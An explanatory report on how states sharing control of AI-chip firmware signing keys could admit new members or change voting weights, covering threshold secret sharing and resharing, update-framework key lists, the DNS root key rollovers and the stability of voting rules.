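# Admitting New States and Changing Voting Weights in a Shared AI Chip Key Arrangement

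## What is a shared key for AI chips, and why would its holders change?

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly in data centres that hold thousands of them. A chip's behaviour depends partly on its circuits and partly on its firmware, the low-level code that runs on it and that its maker can replace after the sale. A *shared key arrangement* is an agreement under which several states jointly control the cryptographic keys that authorise this firmware, or the rules it enforces, so that no single government can change what the chips permit. Researchers have proposed such arrangements as a basis for international agreements on AI. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that one is in force.

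Any such agreement would have to name its members and assign each a number of votes, but the distribution of chip production and computing power will change after it is signed. Admitting a state later, or moving votes between members, means changing who controls keys that a great many working chips already depend on. Some results in cryptography and voting theory are relevant to this problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which periodically reviews its members' votes, has long tried to do something similar.

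### How a chip decides what to run

A digital signature uses two keys, a secret *signing key* that makes signatures and a public *verification key* that can only check them. To issue an update, the holder of the signing key runs the firmware file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The holder uses the signing key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and publishes the file and signature together. The chip stores the verification key. It recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received, uses the key to check the signature against that fingerprint, and rejects the file if the check fails.

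Chips on sale already use signed firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two standard protections. Secure Boot lets a device run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection stops an owner from going back to an older signed version. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 data-centre chip during manufacture, and the chip checks for signed firmware when it starts.

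An attacker who copies the verification key out of a chip gains nothing, since that key cannot make signatures. The holder of the signing key has control, and can issue firmware that caps the size of a training run or requires a new licence every month. The chip's owner cannot write a less restrictive version that the chip will accept. Today the manufacturer holds the signing key. Physical attacks can still get around these restrictions, and Petrie and Aarne say that Secure Boot does not fully resist them.

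A signature keeps unauthorised code off the chip, but an owner who dislikes a new rule can keep the old firmware. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. The chip stops unless it periodically receives a new signed licence, and each licence states the lowest firmware version still allowed. With three-month licences, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. The chips also stop if nobody signs the renewal, so the key holder can shut them down by doing nothing.

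### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal for giving such keys to several states is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and a three-part study for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025.

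The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and its memory. Inside the enclosure, a second processor, called the *guarantee processor*, sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign statements about a workload, for instance that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the details. It can also enforce rules by blocking the chip. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, the system wipes its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that leave the chip useless.

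The system is flexible because its rules are software. Petrie and colleagues leave open who may change them, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works through the version with states. Chips might, for example, block the training of a model above some amount of computation unless it passes safety checks. In the paper's basic configuration, the guarantee processor receives the verification keys of a few major states or blocs during assembly, and all of these "approvers" must sign a new ruleset. A smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current ruleset, so one approver's refusal does not shut down chips everywhere.

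Aarne and Petrie's alternative is a vote, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes and states may hold different numbers of votes. They focus on the approver version because they expect major states to insist on a veto anyway. A state without one would have to worry that the others might pass a ruleset throttling the type of chip it mainly uses.

The arrangement would give states a durable agreement, because a member that comes to regret it cannot rewrite the rules alone. A member that can make its own chips can still leave gradually by producing chips without a guarantee processor, and Aarne and Petrie concede that no ruleset prevents this.

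Almost none of this has been built. The 2024 design came with an effort to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, but its designers did not intend the unit to meet the full security requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026, Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and classed flexHEG verification as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari put cryptographic control of training runs by several parties in the lowest class, "speculative", and lists unsettled questions about it, including how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, and how to choose the signatories.

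The politics are no further along. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include licences enforced through firmware. All eight remain proposals. The debate in Washington is narrower. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) reported that US policymakers increasingly favour location checks on chips to enforce their own government's export controls. But in July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

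### Split keys, key lists and thresholds

States could hold control jointly in two ways. The first is a *split key*, a single signing key that no state holds in full. Each state holds one or more *shares*, pieces that are useless alone, and when enough holders cooperate they can produce an ordinary signature. The chip stores a single verification key and cannot detect which states took part. To move a split key to new holders, the old ones run a *resharing* protocol, which creates shares for the new set without assembling the signing key or changing the verification key on the chips.

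The other way is an *on-chip key list*. Each chip stores every member's verification key and number of votes, along with the number of votes an update needs. Members sign separately, and the chip counts their votes. Petrie and Aarne's published pseudocode takes this approach. It hashes the firmware and checks the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted. It accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. As written, it gives each signer one vote. To support unequal votes, the program would only need to add up the signers' votes instead of counting signers.

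A state's *weight* is the number of votes or shares it holds, and the *access structure* is the full list of combinations of holders that can sign. The *signing threshold* is the total weight needed to approve an ordinary rule or firmware update. The *rule-change threshold* is the weight needed to change the members, the weights or the thresholds themselves, and would normally be higher. Petrie and Aarne make a similar proposal, with a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a set range.

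With a key list, the code that counts the votes is itself firmware. If an ordinary update could replace that code, a coalition that had reached only the signing threshold could install a counter with new weights, without meeting the higher threshold for changing them. The chip therefore has to prevent ordinary updates from changing the counting code or the list.

A *blocking share* is a weight large enough that the other members together fall short of a threshold. If the weights add up to *W* and the threshold is *t*, a member with weight *w* can block when *W* − *w* < *t*, or equivalently *w* > *W* − *t*. Aarne and Petrie give the requirement as "at least n-k votes", where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the threshold. Strictly, a state needs one more vote than that, since a state with exactly *n* − *k* votes leaves the others with *k*, which is enough.

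### A worked example

In an invented arrangement, five members share 100 votes. A has 40, B has 20, C and D have 15 each, and E has 10. Signing requires 60 votes, and changing the rules requires 75.

| Members who agree | Total weight | Ordinary update (60) | Rule change (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 55 | no | no |
| A, B | 60 | yes | no |
| B, C, D, E | 60 | yes | no |
| A, C, D | 70 | yes | no |
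| A, B, C | 75 | yes | yes |
| A, C, D, E | 80 | yes | yes |

B, C, D and E hold exactly 60 votes between them, enough to sign an ordinary update without A but well short of the 75 needed to change the rules. Blocking an ordinary update takes more than 40 votes, and blocking a rule change takes more than 25. A has 40 votes, so it can block a rule change alone but falls just short of blocking an ordinary update. No other member can block either one alone. C and D together can block a rule change with their 30 votes, while C and E, with 25, fall just short.

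These margins can be very thin. If one vote moves from E to A, the other four have 59 votes between them, and A can then block every firmware update as well as every rule change.

That one vote matters a great deal because security patches are also firmware updates. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a flaw in the devices, uses it to escape the rules, and then withholds its signature from any further change so that everyone else stays bound. In the example scheme, the other four can patch the flaw over A's objection. But the same four can also sign a rule aimed at A's own chips, because A's blocking share protects its seat and its votes but not its data centres.

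It also means that no new member can join without A's agreement. Both *accession* (the entry of a new member) and *reweighting* (a change in existing members' weights) must meet the rule-change threshold.

### Why the holders would change

The most obvious reason to change the holders is that a new state starts producing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and Aarne and Petrie observed in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Ansari expects production to stay concentrated enough for hardware controls to work for only a short time. A verification key binds only the chips that carry it. If a state outside the group learns to make competitive AI chips, it can build and sell them without any key, and the members' rules will cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power. A new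 producer would therefore have strong bargaining power, because members who didn't offer it votes would have to accept an unrestricted supply of chips.

Computing power can also shift among the members. Suppose C builds data centres until it hosts more of the governed chips than A does. The rules now restrict C the most, but C has 15 votes, while A has 40 and can block any correction. Such a shift is likely because the hardware would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Founders who set the voting weights at the start of that period would be dividing control of data centres that mostly did not exist yet.

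A simple model in Aarne and Petrie suggests which states might stay out at first and join later. It sets the value of cooperation at 1. Racing alone is worth *U* × (1 − *p*) × *q*, where *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the state's chance of winning if it does not. Cooperation is the better choice when this product is below 1. With their illustrative values of 1.5 for *U* and 0.1 for *p*, the break-even point for *q* is about 0.74. A state that puts its chances at 80% gets 1.08 from racing and stays out. If its rivals catch up and its chances fall to 60%, racing is worth only 0.81, so it does better to join. The figures are rough because the model has only two players and treats losing as worth nothing, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that some latecomers would be among the strongest states, which would be unlikely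 to accept as few votes as E's ten.

Small states might join late for a different reason. Aarne and Petrie think these states would have little motive to join a group made up only of powerful approvers, and suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver. A bloc that formed after the founding would need a new seat.

Some of the proposal's backers expect to start with few members. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Davidad wanted control to be able to begin with one state or a few and become multilateral later without a new batch of hardware. This requires "a quorum to change the quorum".

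## How can holders be added or reweighted without replacing the chips?

A quorum of the current holders can add or reweight holders by resharing a split key, which needs no update to the chips, or by signing a new key list, which every chip has to receive. Cryptographers worked out resharing in the 1990s, and software projects routinely replace key lists. There is no public record of governments using either method to move votes among themselves.

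### Splitting a key

Most split keys use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split a secret number, a dealer picks a random line whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret and gives each holder the line's height at a different nonzero *x*. Any two holders can then recover the secret, because two points determine a straight line. A parabola takes three points to determine, so using one would require three holders.

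This example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 22 becomes 5. (Real keys often use a prime number nearly 80 digits long.) The secret is 5, which is the value of the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by calculating *f*(0) = 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The multipliers 2 and −1, called *Lagrange coefficients*, depend only on which holders take part. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16 there is a line that passes through its share.

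The holders never compute this sum directly when they sign. In the simplest schemes, each holder makes a partial signature from its own share, and the partial signatures are combined with the same multipliers into an ordinary signature. The group can also create the key without a dealer, who would otherwise know all of it. Each holder picks a random polynomial and sends every holder a value from it. Each holder then adds the values it receives to get its share. The key is the sum of the holders' secrets, which nobody ever combines.

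### Resharing, step by step

Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia showed in *Redistributing Secret Shares to New Access Structures and Its Applications* (1997) how to move a split secret to new holders without assembling it. Current protocols follow the same plan. One of them, *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026), is designed for services that must keep one key for many years while the machines and organisations behind it change.

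Suppose the three holders want to admit a fourth and raise the threshold from two to three.

1. Holders 1 and 2 each multiply their share by its Lagrange coefficient. Holder 1 gets 2 × 8 = 16. Holder 2 gets −11, which is 6 modulo 17. The two values add up to the secret, but neither holder sees the other's.
2. Each of them splits its value again with a random polynomial. Signing will now take three holders, so they use parabolas: 16 + 2*x* + *x*² for holder 1 and 6 + *x* + 3*x*² for holder 2.
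3. Each privately sends every new holder the height of its parabola at that holder's point.
4. Every new holder adds the two numbers it receives. The sum is its new share.

| New holder | From old holder 1 | From old holder 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The new shares lie on the parabola 5 + 3*x* + 4*x*², so the secret is still 5 and the verification key on the chips still matches. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would recover the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 10 + 16 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, and any other three would get the same answer. Old holder 3 received a new share although it contributed nothing. The other two old holders could have given it no share, so expelling a member takes no more work than admitting one.

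A dishonest holder could ruin the process by splitting the wrong value. If holder 2 split 7 instead of 6, the new shares would encode the secret 6, and the chips would reject every signature made with them. *Towards Threshold Key Exchange Protocols* (Kolegov, Khalniyazova and Varlakov, 2021) therefore has each old holder broadcast data that recipients can use to check its new pieces. Sharma and Srivastava also require each holder to prove that the value it splits is the one its certified old share implies. A holder that cheats fails the proof in public, and the others can start again without it.

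Kolegov and colleagues split keys for setting up encrypted connections, and Sharma and Srivastava split the key of a function that servers compute on a client's hidden input. Neither protocol produces firmware signatures, but the resharing step works on the shares and hardly depends on what the key is for, so it carries over to the common elliptic-curve signatures. Resharing shouldn't take long, since generating a split key from scratch took about 2.4 seconds when Kolegov and colleagues simulated three holders connected over long distances. They offer no formal security proofs for their protocol.

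The same idea protects against an attacker who steals one state's share this year and another's three years later, and who could combine them if the shares had not changed. In Sharma and Srivastava's scheme, the holders periodically add random polynomials that are zero at *x* = 0. Adding 4*x* to the original line gives 5 + 7*x*, with shares 12, 2 and 9 and the same secret. A share stolen before the change then can't be combined with one stolen after it to recover the secret. For example, holder 1's old share of 8 and holder 2's new share of 2 give 14 instead of 5.

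### The old shares still work

Resharing creates new shares, but the old ones still work. In the example the threshold has risen to three, yet holders 1 and 2 can still use their old shares to recover the signing key, 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Holder 3 can do the same with either of them. The chips will accept whatever they sign, because the verification key has not changed. Rollback protection doesn't help, since the old holders can put any version number on their firmware.

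Sharma and Srivastava assume in their security analysis that honest holders erase their old shares and that an attacker obtains fewer shares than the threshold from any one period. Erasure is a reasonable assumption for a company replacing its own servers, but a government that has just lost votes has a motive to keep a copy of its old share. Suppose the five members of the example scheme reshare their key to cut A from 40 votes to 30. If A and B have both saved their old shares, they hold 60 of the old 100 votes and can sign without the other three members for as long as the chips run. The other members could not detect the copies, and the signatures would look like any others.

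Nobody can prove that every copy of a number has been destroyed. The closest substitute is to destroy the devices that hold it in front of witnesses, as the people who run the internet's root key do. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* is a schedule of meetings where staff use, replace or destroy the key and its equipment in front of trusted outsiders. It lists ceremonies in April and August 2026 to destroy four old hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the key, and one in April 2027 to delete a retired key. Witnesses can confirm that a device has been destroyed, but they can't rule out that someone copied the key earlier. States could keep their shares only in modules that are built not to export them, but then each state would have to trust the others' modules.

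The danger is limited because signing takes 60 old votes' worth of shares from the same generation. If members with more than 40 of the old votes actually erase their shares, the rest can never reach 60. A group that large can therefore protect itself by erasing its own copies, without trusting anyone else. A has exactly 40 old votes, one too few, so it would need one other member to erase its shares as well.

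### Turning votes into shares

Shamir's scheme treats all shares alike, so a state with more votes has to hold more of them. Shamir suggested this approach, giving a company president three shares and a vice-president two. The weights in the example scheme are all multiples of five, so 20 shares are enough: eight for A, four for B, three each for C and D, and two for E, with a signing threshold of 12.

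Reweighting can upset this division. Suppose B gives two votes to A, which leaves A with 42 and B with 18. The four holders other than A now have 58 votes between them, so A should be able to block every firmware update. But at five votes per share, A's votes come to 8.4 shares and B's to 3.6, which round to eight and four, as before. The other four still hold 12 shares and can sign without A, so the key does not enforce the veto A has under the agreement.

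Dividing 100 shares of one vote each among the holders would allow voting weights in whole percentages, and five governments could easily manage that many shares. Percentages with two decimal places would need up to 10,000. Blockchains, where hundreds of participants hold very uneven stakes, have the same problem. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2024) proposes a method that looks for small whole numbers of shares that satisfy a condition such as "any group with less than a third of the weight gets less than half of the shares". The total number of shares then depends on the number of holders, not on the size or precision of the weights.

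The drawback is that rounding determines whether a group can act if its weight falls in the gap between a third and a half. That may be tolerable on a large blockchain. But in an arrangement of five states, one vote either side of 60 decides who has a veto, so a gap of even a few per cent would make the terms the founders bargained over depend on rounding.

With so few members, it is easier to search for an exact answer. Eight shares reproduce the example scheme's signing rule exactly: three for A, two for B, and one each for C, D and E, with a threshold of five. A and B can sign, as can A, C and D, or everyone except A. A and C fall short, just as they do with 55 votes. The same eight shares can't also express the 75-vote rule, because A, B and C meet that rule and A, B and E don't, yet C and E have one share each. A split key has only one threshold anyway. Any coalition that can sign can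 therefore also reshare the key, and whether the agreement should permit that is a question of what majority resharing should require.

### Replacing the list on the chip

The Update Framework (TUF) is a widely used specification for secure software updates. A device that follows it ships with a *root file*, which lists the trusted root keys and how many of them must sign. The holders of the root keys authorize other keys for everyday work such as approving software. This division suits a shared key arrangement because the chip can apply the rule-change threshold to the root file and the signing threshold to everything else.

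In The Update Framework (TUF), holders change the root keys by publishing a new root file. A device accepts the new file only if it is signed by enough old keys to meet the old file's threshold and enough new keys to meet the new file's threshold. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. TUF counts each key once, so a chip would have to add up the signers' weights instead, or a holder with a weight of 40 would need 40 keys.

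Suppose a sixth state, F, is to join the example scheme with 20 votes. The total rises to 120, and the members raise the thresholds in proportion, to 72 and, for rule changes, 90. A, B and C support the change, and their 75 votes meet the rule-change threshold on the old list. On the new list, 75 votes fall short of 90, so the chips reject the list until F also signs, bringing the total to 95. This second test confirms that F's key works and that F has accepted the terms. Without it, a list full of mistyped keys could pass the first test and leave chips that nobody could update.

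Each new root file must have a version number exactly one higher than the last. A chip that leaves the factory with list 1 and first connects when the members have reached list 6 has to fetch lists 2 through 6 in order and check each against the one before it. The members must therefore keep every past list available, but states that have since left do not have to sign anything again. If a check fails, the chip keeps its current file and tries again later. With a split key, none of this is needed, because the signature stays the same when the holders change, and even a chip that has spent three years in a warehouse will accept it at once.

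### When the chip's owner resists

TUF was designed to stop attackers who intercept traffic or take over a download server, on the assumption that the device's owner wants the update. But the owner of a governed chip may prefer the old list, for instance because it gives the owner's government more votes.

Such an owner could let the chip accept a new list and then restore a saved copy of the old one. TUF requires the device to store the current root file permanently, but someone with physical access can often rewrite its storage. Chips can prevent this with a row of fuses, which cannot be restored once blown and so form a counter that only goes up. The chip blows one fuse with each new list, then rejects any list with a lower number. A row of 64 allows 64 changes, and the designer has to choose the length before anyone knows how often the membership will change. If the manufacturer instead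 burns the members' keys directly into fuses, with no spare room and no way to revoke a key, the founding membership is fixed for the life of the chip. A safer design would fuse in only the fingerprint of the first list and treat that as the start of the chain.

The owner could also keep new lists from reaching the chip. The expiring licences that Petrie and Aarne propose don't solve this if enough old members are willing to help the owner. Suppose list 6 cuts A's votes. A chip still on list 5 counts votes by the old weights, so old members who together hold 60 of those votes can keep signing licences for it. TUF protects against this by putting an expiry date on the root file, after which the device stops trusting it. The chip then needs a clock that its owner can't set back.

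In the example scheme, an expiry date would make the members choose between two risks. If renewing the list takes 75 votes, A can shut down every chip by refusing to renew it. If renewing an unchanged list takes only 60, the old members can keep a chip on list 5 indefinitely with those same 60 votes.

Old keys, like old shares, remain dangerous. A chip on list 5 will accept any list numbered 6 that has enough signatures from list 5's members. If states with 75 old votes kept their keys, they could sign a rival list 6, and the chip would have no way to distinguish it from the genuine one. But this attack needs 75 votes, whereas one using old shares needs only 60, and it works only on chips that haven't yet moved to the real list 6.

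Stolen root keys are worse because thieves can use them to sign a new root file that devices will trust. Xu (2023), in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, asked TUF's mailing list what a carmaker should do if this happened, since its cars would then reject the carmaker's own next root file. Recalling millions of vehicles would cost too much, so Xu suggested wiping the cars' files and restarting from version 1.

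Justin Cappos, whose earlier research TUF builds on, objected that this would mean trusting the oldest keys forever, including any that later turned out to be weak. He added that most organisations have about five root keys, require two or three signatures, and keep the keys on hardware devices in places such as safes. They use the keys every six months or so, mainly to check that none has gone missing. The TUF specification says that safe recovery is "nearly impossible" if someone steals enough keys to meet the threshold. For AI chips, the equivalent of a recall would be opening servers in data centres around the world, some in countries that benefit from the theft.

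### Two changes to the internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the Domain Name System (DNS), has twice replaced a key that a huge number of machines depend on. DNS turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that attackers can't forge the answers. All these signatures lead back to one root key, which ICANN manages through IANA. The machines that check the signatures, called resolvers, each store the root verification key. Internet providers run many of them.

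The DNS root has nothing above it to authenticate a new key, so the old key has to sign the new one, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains. If a resolver keeps seeing the new key under a valid signature for 30 days, it adds that key to the ones it trusts. Software vendors also include the new key in their regular updates, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

ICANN planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, and that some of the reports made no sense, such as those naming keys the root had never used. ICANN postponed the change for a year, studied the reports, and contacted operators and software developers who seemed unprepared. The change went ahead in October 2018 with few disruptions. APNIC Labs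 quoted ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time, and ICANN did not yet know whether the new key had caused them.

The plan was to change the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic interrupted the in-person key ceremonies. Then staff generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it because the hardware that held it had reached the end of its support. They generated another in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted it.

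The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, as scheduled, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says that ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October and was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The key is due to be deleted that April, three years after the process began.

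This is good evidence that an old key can introduce a new one to a large and scattered population of machines, given enough notice, but it does not fully apply to chips. Resolver operators had a strong incentive to keep up because a resolver without the new key stops working properly, and an administrator can fix one by editing a file. If chip owners could make the same repair, they could also install any list they liked. The key change transferred no votes, because ICANN was in charge before and after.

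It is also hard to know which DNS resolvers are ready for a new root key. In April 2026 APNIC tested resolvers through online advertisements and found that fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have the new key. APNIC called a closely related result improbable and blamed the way DNS handles failed queries. The changeover in October was quiet, which suggests that APNIC was right. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trust the root key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Readiness could be easier to measure with governed chips, because they would have to request licences regularly and could include a signed statement of their current list in each request. The members would then know how many chips a change had reached before they relied on it.

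### What members can see, and whom they depend on

A chip cannot detect who took part in a split-key signature, so a coalition with enough votes to sign could reshare the key to an outsider, and A might never find out. With a key list, any state can take a chip from its own data centre, read the list, and see which members signed each update. This is probably the strongest argument for the list for governments that don't trust one another.

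Both methods depend on the old holders. Resharing requires enough of them to exchange private messages in a single coordinated session, and Kolegov and colleagues note that the protocol also needs a broadcast channel on which everyone receives the same message. Holders can sign a new list one at a time over several weeks. If members with a blocking share lose their keys or leave, neither method can change the holders or their weights. Under a split key, only the signing threshold determines whether a loss blocks the change. In the example scheme, losing A's 40 votes would leave the other four members just able to reshare, but unable to sign a new list.

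DNS operators can fall back on vendors' software updates if the normal procedure fails. An equivalent for chips would be a recovery key held by the manufacturer, but this would let whichever government has authority over the manufacturer override everyone else, which a shared key arrangement is supposed to end.

### Signatures that survive quantum computers

Most split-key protocols use elliptic-curve signatures, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the signing key from the verification key. APNIC points out that this concern grows the longer a key is in service, and that the internet's root keys have each been used for about eight years. An AI chip could plausibly run for nearly as long. Resharing can't help, because it keeps the same verification key by design. A new list can introduce keys of a new type, as long as the chip has the code to check them. DNS managers treat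 a change of key type as a separate step from an ordinary key change. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), a consultation on changing the root key's signature algorithm, received 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical objections.

Designers could avoid the problem by using quantum-resistant signatures from the start, but their signing keys are harder to split among holders. The US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems, known as CNSA 2.0, allow three kinds for firmware: LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA.

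LMS and XMSS build signatures from hash functions. The hash of a sum has no useful relation to the sum of the hashes, so partial signatures can't be added together as they can with Shamir's shares. Kelsey, Lang and Lucks describe a way around this in *Turning Hash-Based Signatures into Distributed Signatures and Threshold Signatures*, but it requires a public file that can run to gigabytes and a trusted dealer who creates the whole key. The dealer makes it unsuitable for states that want no one ever to hold the key. The US standards body NIST also forbids hardware that holds an LMS or XMSS key from exporting it, which makes it hard to pass pieces of the key to new holders.

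ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is more promising because its keys do have a structure that allows addition. However, a signer must discard candidate signatures that would leak information about the key, and the holders have to do this together without showing one another the rejects. *Threshold Signatures Reloaded* (Borin, Celi and colleagues, 2025) achieves this for up to six holders. That is enough for five states if each counts as one holder, but not for the eight equal shares in the earlier example. *Efficient, Scalable Threshold ML-DSA Signatures* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2025) supports larger groups with general methods for computing on split data, but it relies on the assumption that a majority of the holders are honest. That assumption gives no protection against a coalition with 55 of 100 votes, which should not be able to sign in the example scheme.

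Resharing an ML-DSA key should be possible in principle when the holders keep it in Shamir-style shares. Resharing is harder in designs that need small shares, because adding up pieces from several old holders makes the shares grow. Sharma and Srivastava's protocol combines resharing with quantum resistance, but it does not produce a signature that a chip could check.

A key list mostly avoids these difficulties because each member signs alone with a standard algorithm. Five signatures at ML-DSA's highest security level take up about 23 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a firmware file. A state that distrusts another's cryptographic standards could even choose its own algorithm, provided the chips can verify its signatures.

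Members could also combine the two methods. The bloc of smaller states that Aarne and Petrie suggest could hold a split key that appears on the list as a single entry. The bloc could then admit a state by resharing, without updating any chips. Former members who had kept their old shares could misuse only the bloc's own votes. Moving votes between the bloc and other members would still require a new list.

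## How large a majority should be able to change the majority rule?

Davidad's "quorum to change the quorum" can act more slowly than the quorum for ordinary policies. In the same talk, Davidad suggested that chips might accept a new policy as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency, but nobody needs to admit a member that quickly. Davidad gave no figure for the size of either quorum.

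Davidad also wanted members to be able to permanently narrow the range of future policies. They could then promise, for example, that the chips will never block computations below a certain size, and no later majority could break the promise. Petrie and Aarne point out that this requires a part of the chip's logic that no update can modify. One option is a permanent fallback that always lets the chip run at reduced performance. But if the fallback had a security flaw, the members couldn't patch it without the users' cooperation.

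Many states would probably want, above all, a promise that future rules won't single them out. Aarne and Petrie think it would be hard to define "singling out" precisely enough for a chip to check. They consider a ratchet more feasible, where the rules can only become more permissive. But a ratchet would also prevent members from adding a restriction after discovering a new danger.

An irreversible update is in effect a rule that no number of votes can change. If 60 of the 100 votes were enough to pass one, even all 100 could not undo it later. An irreversible update should therefore require at least as many votes as a change of membership.

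### When the key requires less than the treaty

In the example scheme, the treaty requires 75 votes to change the members or their weights. A split key can't enforce this, because any group that can sign can also reshare. B, C, D and E, with 60 votes, can issue new shares to themselves and none to A. Once they erase their old shares, A's are useless. A then loses its say in ordinary updates and its veto over rule changes. A and B also hold 60 votes together, so they could do the same to C, D and E.

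This would breach the treaty, and A could respond by imposing sanctions or withdrawing. But the chips in A's own data centres would still accept whatever the other four signed.

Designers could narrow the gap by splitting two keys instead of one. The first, with a threshold of 60, would sign ordinary updates. The second, with a threshold of 75, would sign only statements naming the current ordinary key. Members with 75 votes could then undo an expulsion by naming a new ordinary key. But A would need 35 votes from the states that had just expelled it.

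An on-chip key list can enforce the 75-vote requirement, as long as ordinary updates can't rewrite the list or the counting code. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode lacks this protection because it applies a single number *k* to every firmware file. Labelling some updates as ordinary would not help, since a coalition with 60 votes could give that label to a rule change. The list and the counting code would have to be in storage that ordinary firmware cannot write to and that the chip unlocks only for an update with 75 votes.

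Ordinary rules can make even a well-protected list ineffective. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, warns that ordinary powers over budgets, appointments and emergencies can turn a higher-level voting rule into "a dead letter". In the chip arrangement, 60 votes could pass an ordinary rule requiring every chip to get a weekly licence from a server run by B. B would then decide which chips ran, even though A kept its 40 votes on the list.

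A mismatch can also work in a member's favour. Suppose the treaty lets members with 60 votes expel a state that cheats, but the chips still require 75. If A cheats, the others can expel it under the treaty, but it will keep its votes on every chip.

### Which voting rules survive a vote on the rules?

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to replace them. In their model, *n* voters have one vote each, and a change to the status quo passes if at least *s* of them support it. Voter *i* knows only the probability *p*ᵢ that it will support a future proposal, and the voters' opinions are independent. Each voter gets 1 when a decision goes its way and 0 when it doesn't, so it prefers the rule under which it expects to win most often.

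A rule *s* is *self-stable* if, for every alternative *s*′, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s*′ to *s*, so no alternative can win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

If all the voters have the same *p*, each of them prefers a simple majority, even if they all expect to oppose 99% of proposals. A voter who knows only that the group will split is more likely to be on the larger side, and so wants the larger side to win.

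This agreement can disappear when voters differ in how likely they are to support a proposal. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, voters 1, 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a proposal, voter 4 has a 3/8 chance, and voter 5 has a 3/16 chance. The voters less likely to support a proposal want higher thresholds, and every possible rule has enough opponents to replace it.

| Votes needed now | Who wants a different rule | What they would change it to |
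|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | 2 |
| 2 | voters 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | voters 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 5 | all five | 4 |

The group would switch back and forth between requiring two votes and requiring three. A separate threshold for rule changes stops this. If ordinary decisions take three votes and rule changes take four, voters 1 to 3 are one vote short of lowering the threshold for ordinary decisions, and only voter 5 wants to raise it.

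Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every group. This is because a simple majority gives the voters the most wins in total, so no other rule can make all of them better off. When the number of voters is odd, a threshold of one vote fewer than unanimity is enough for changing the rule.

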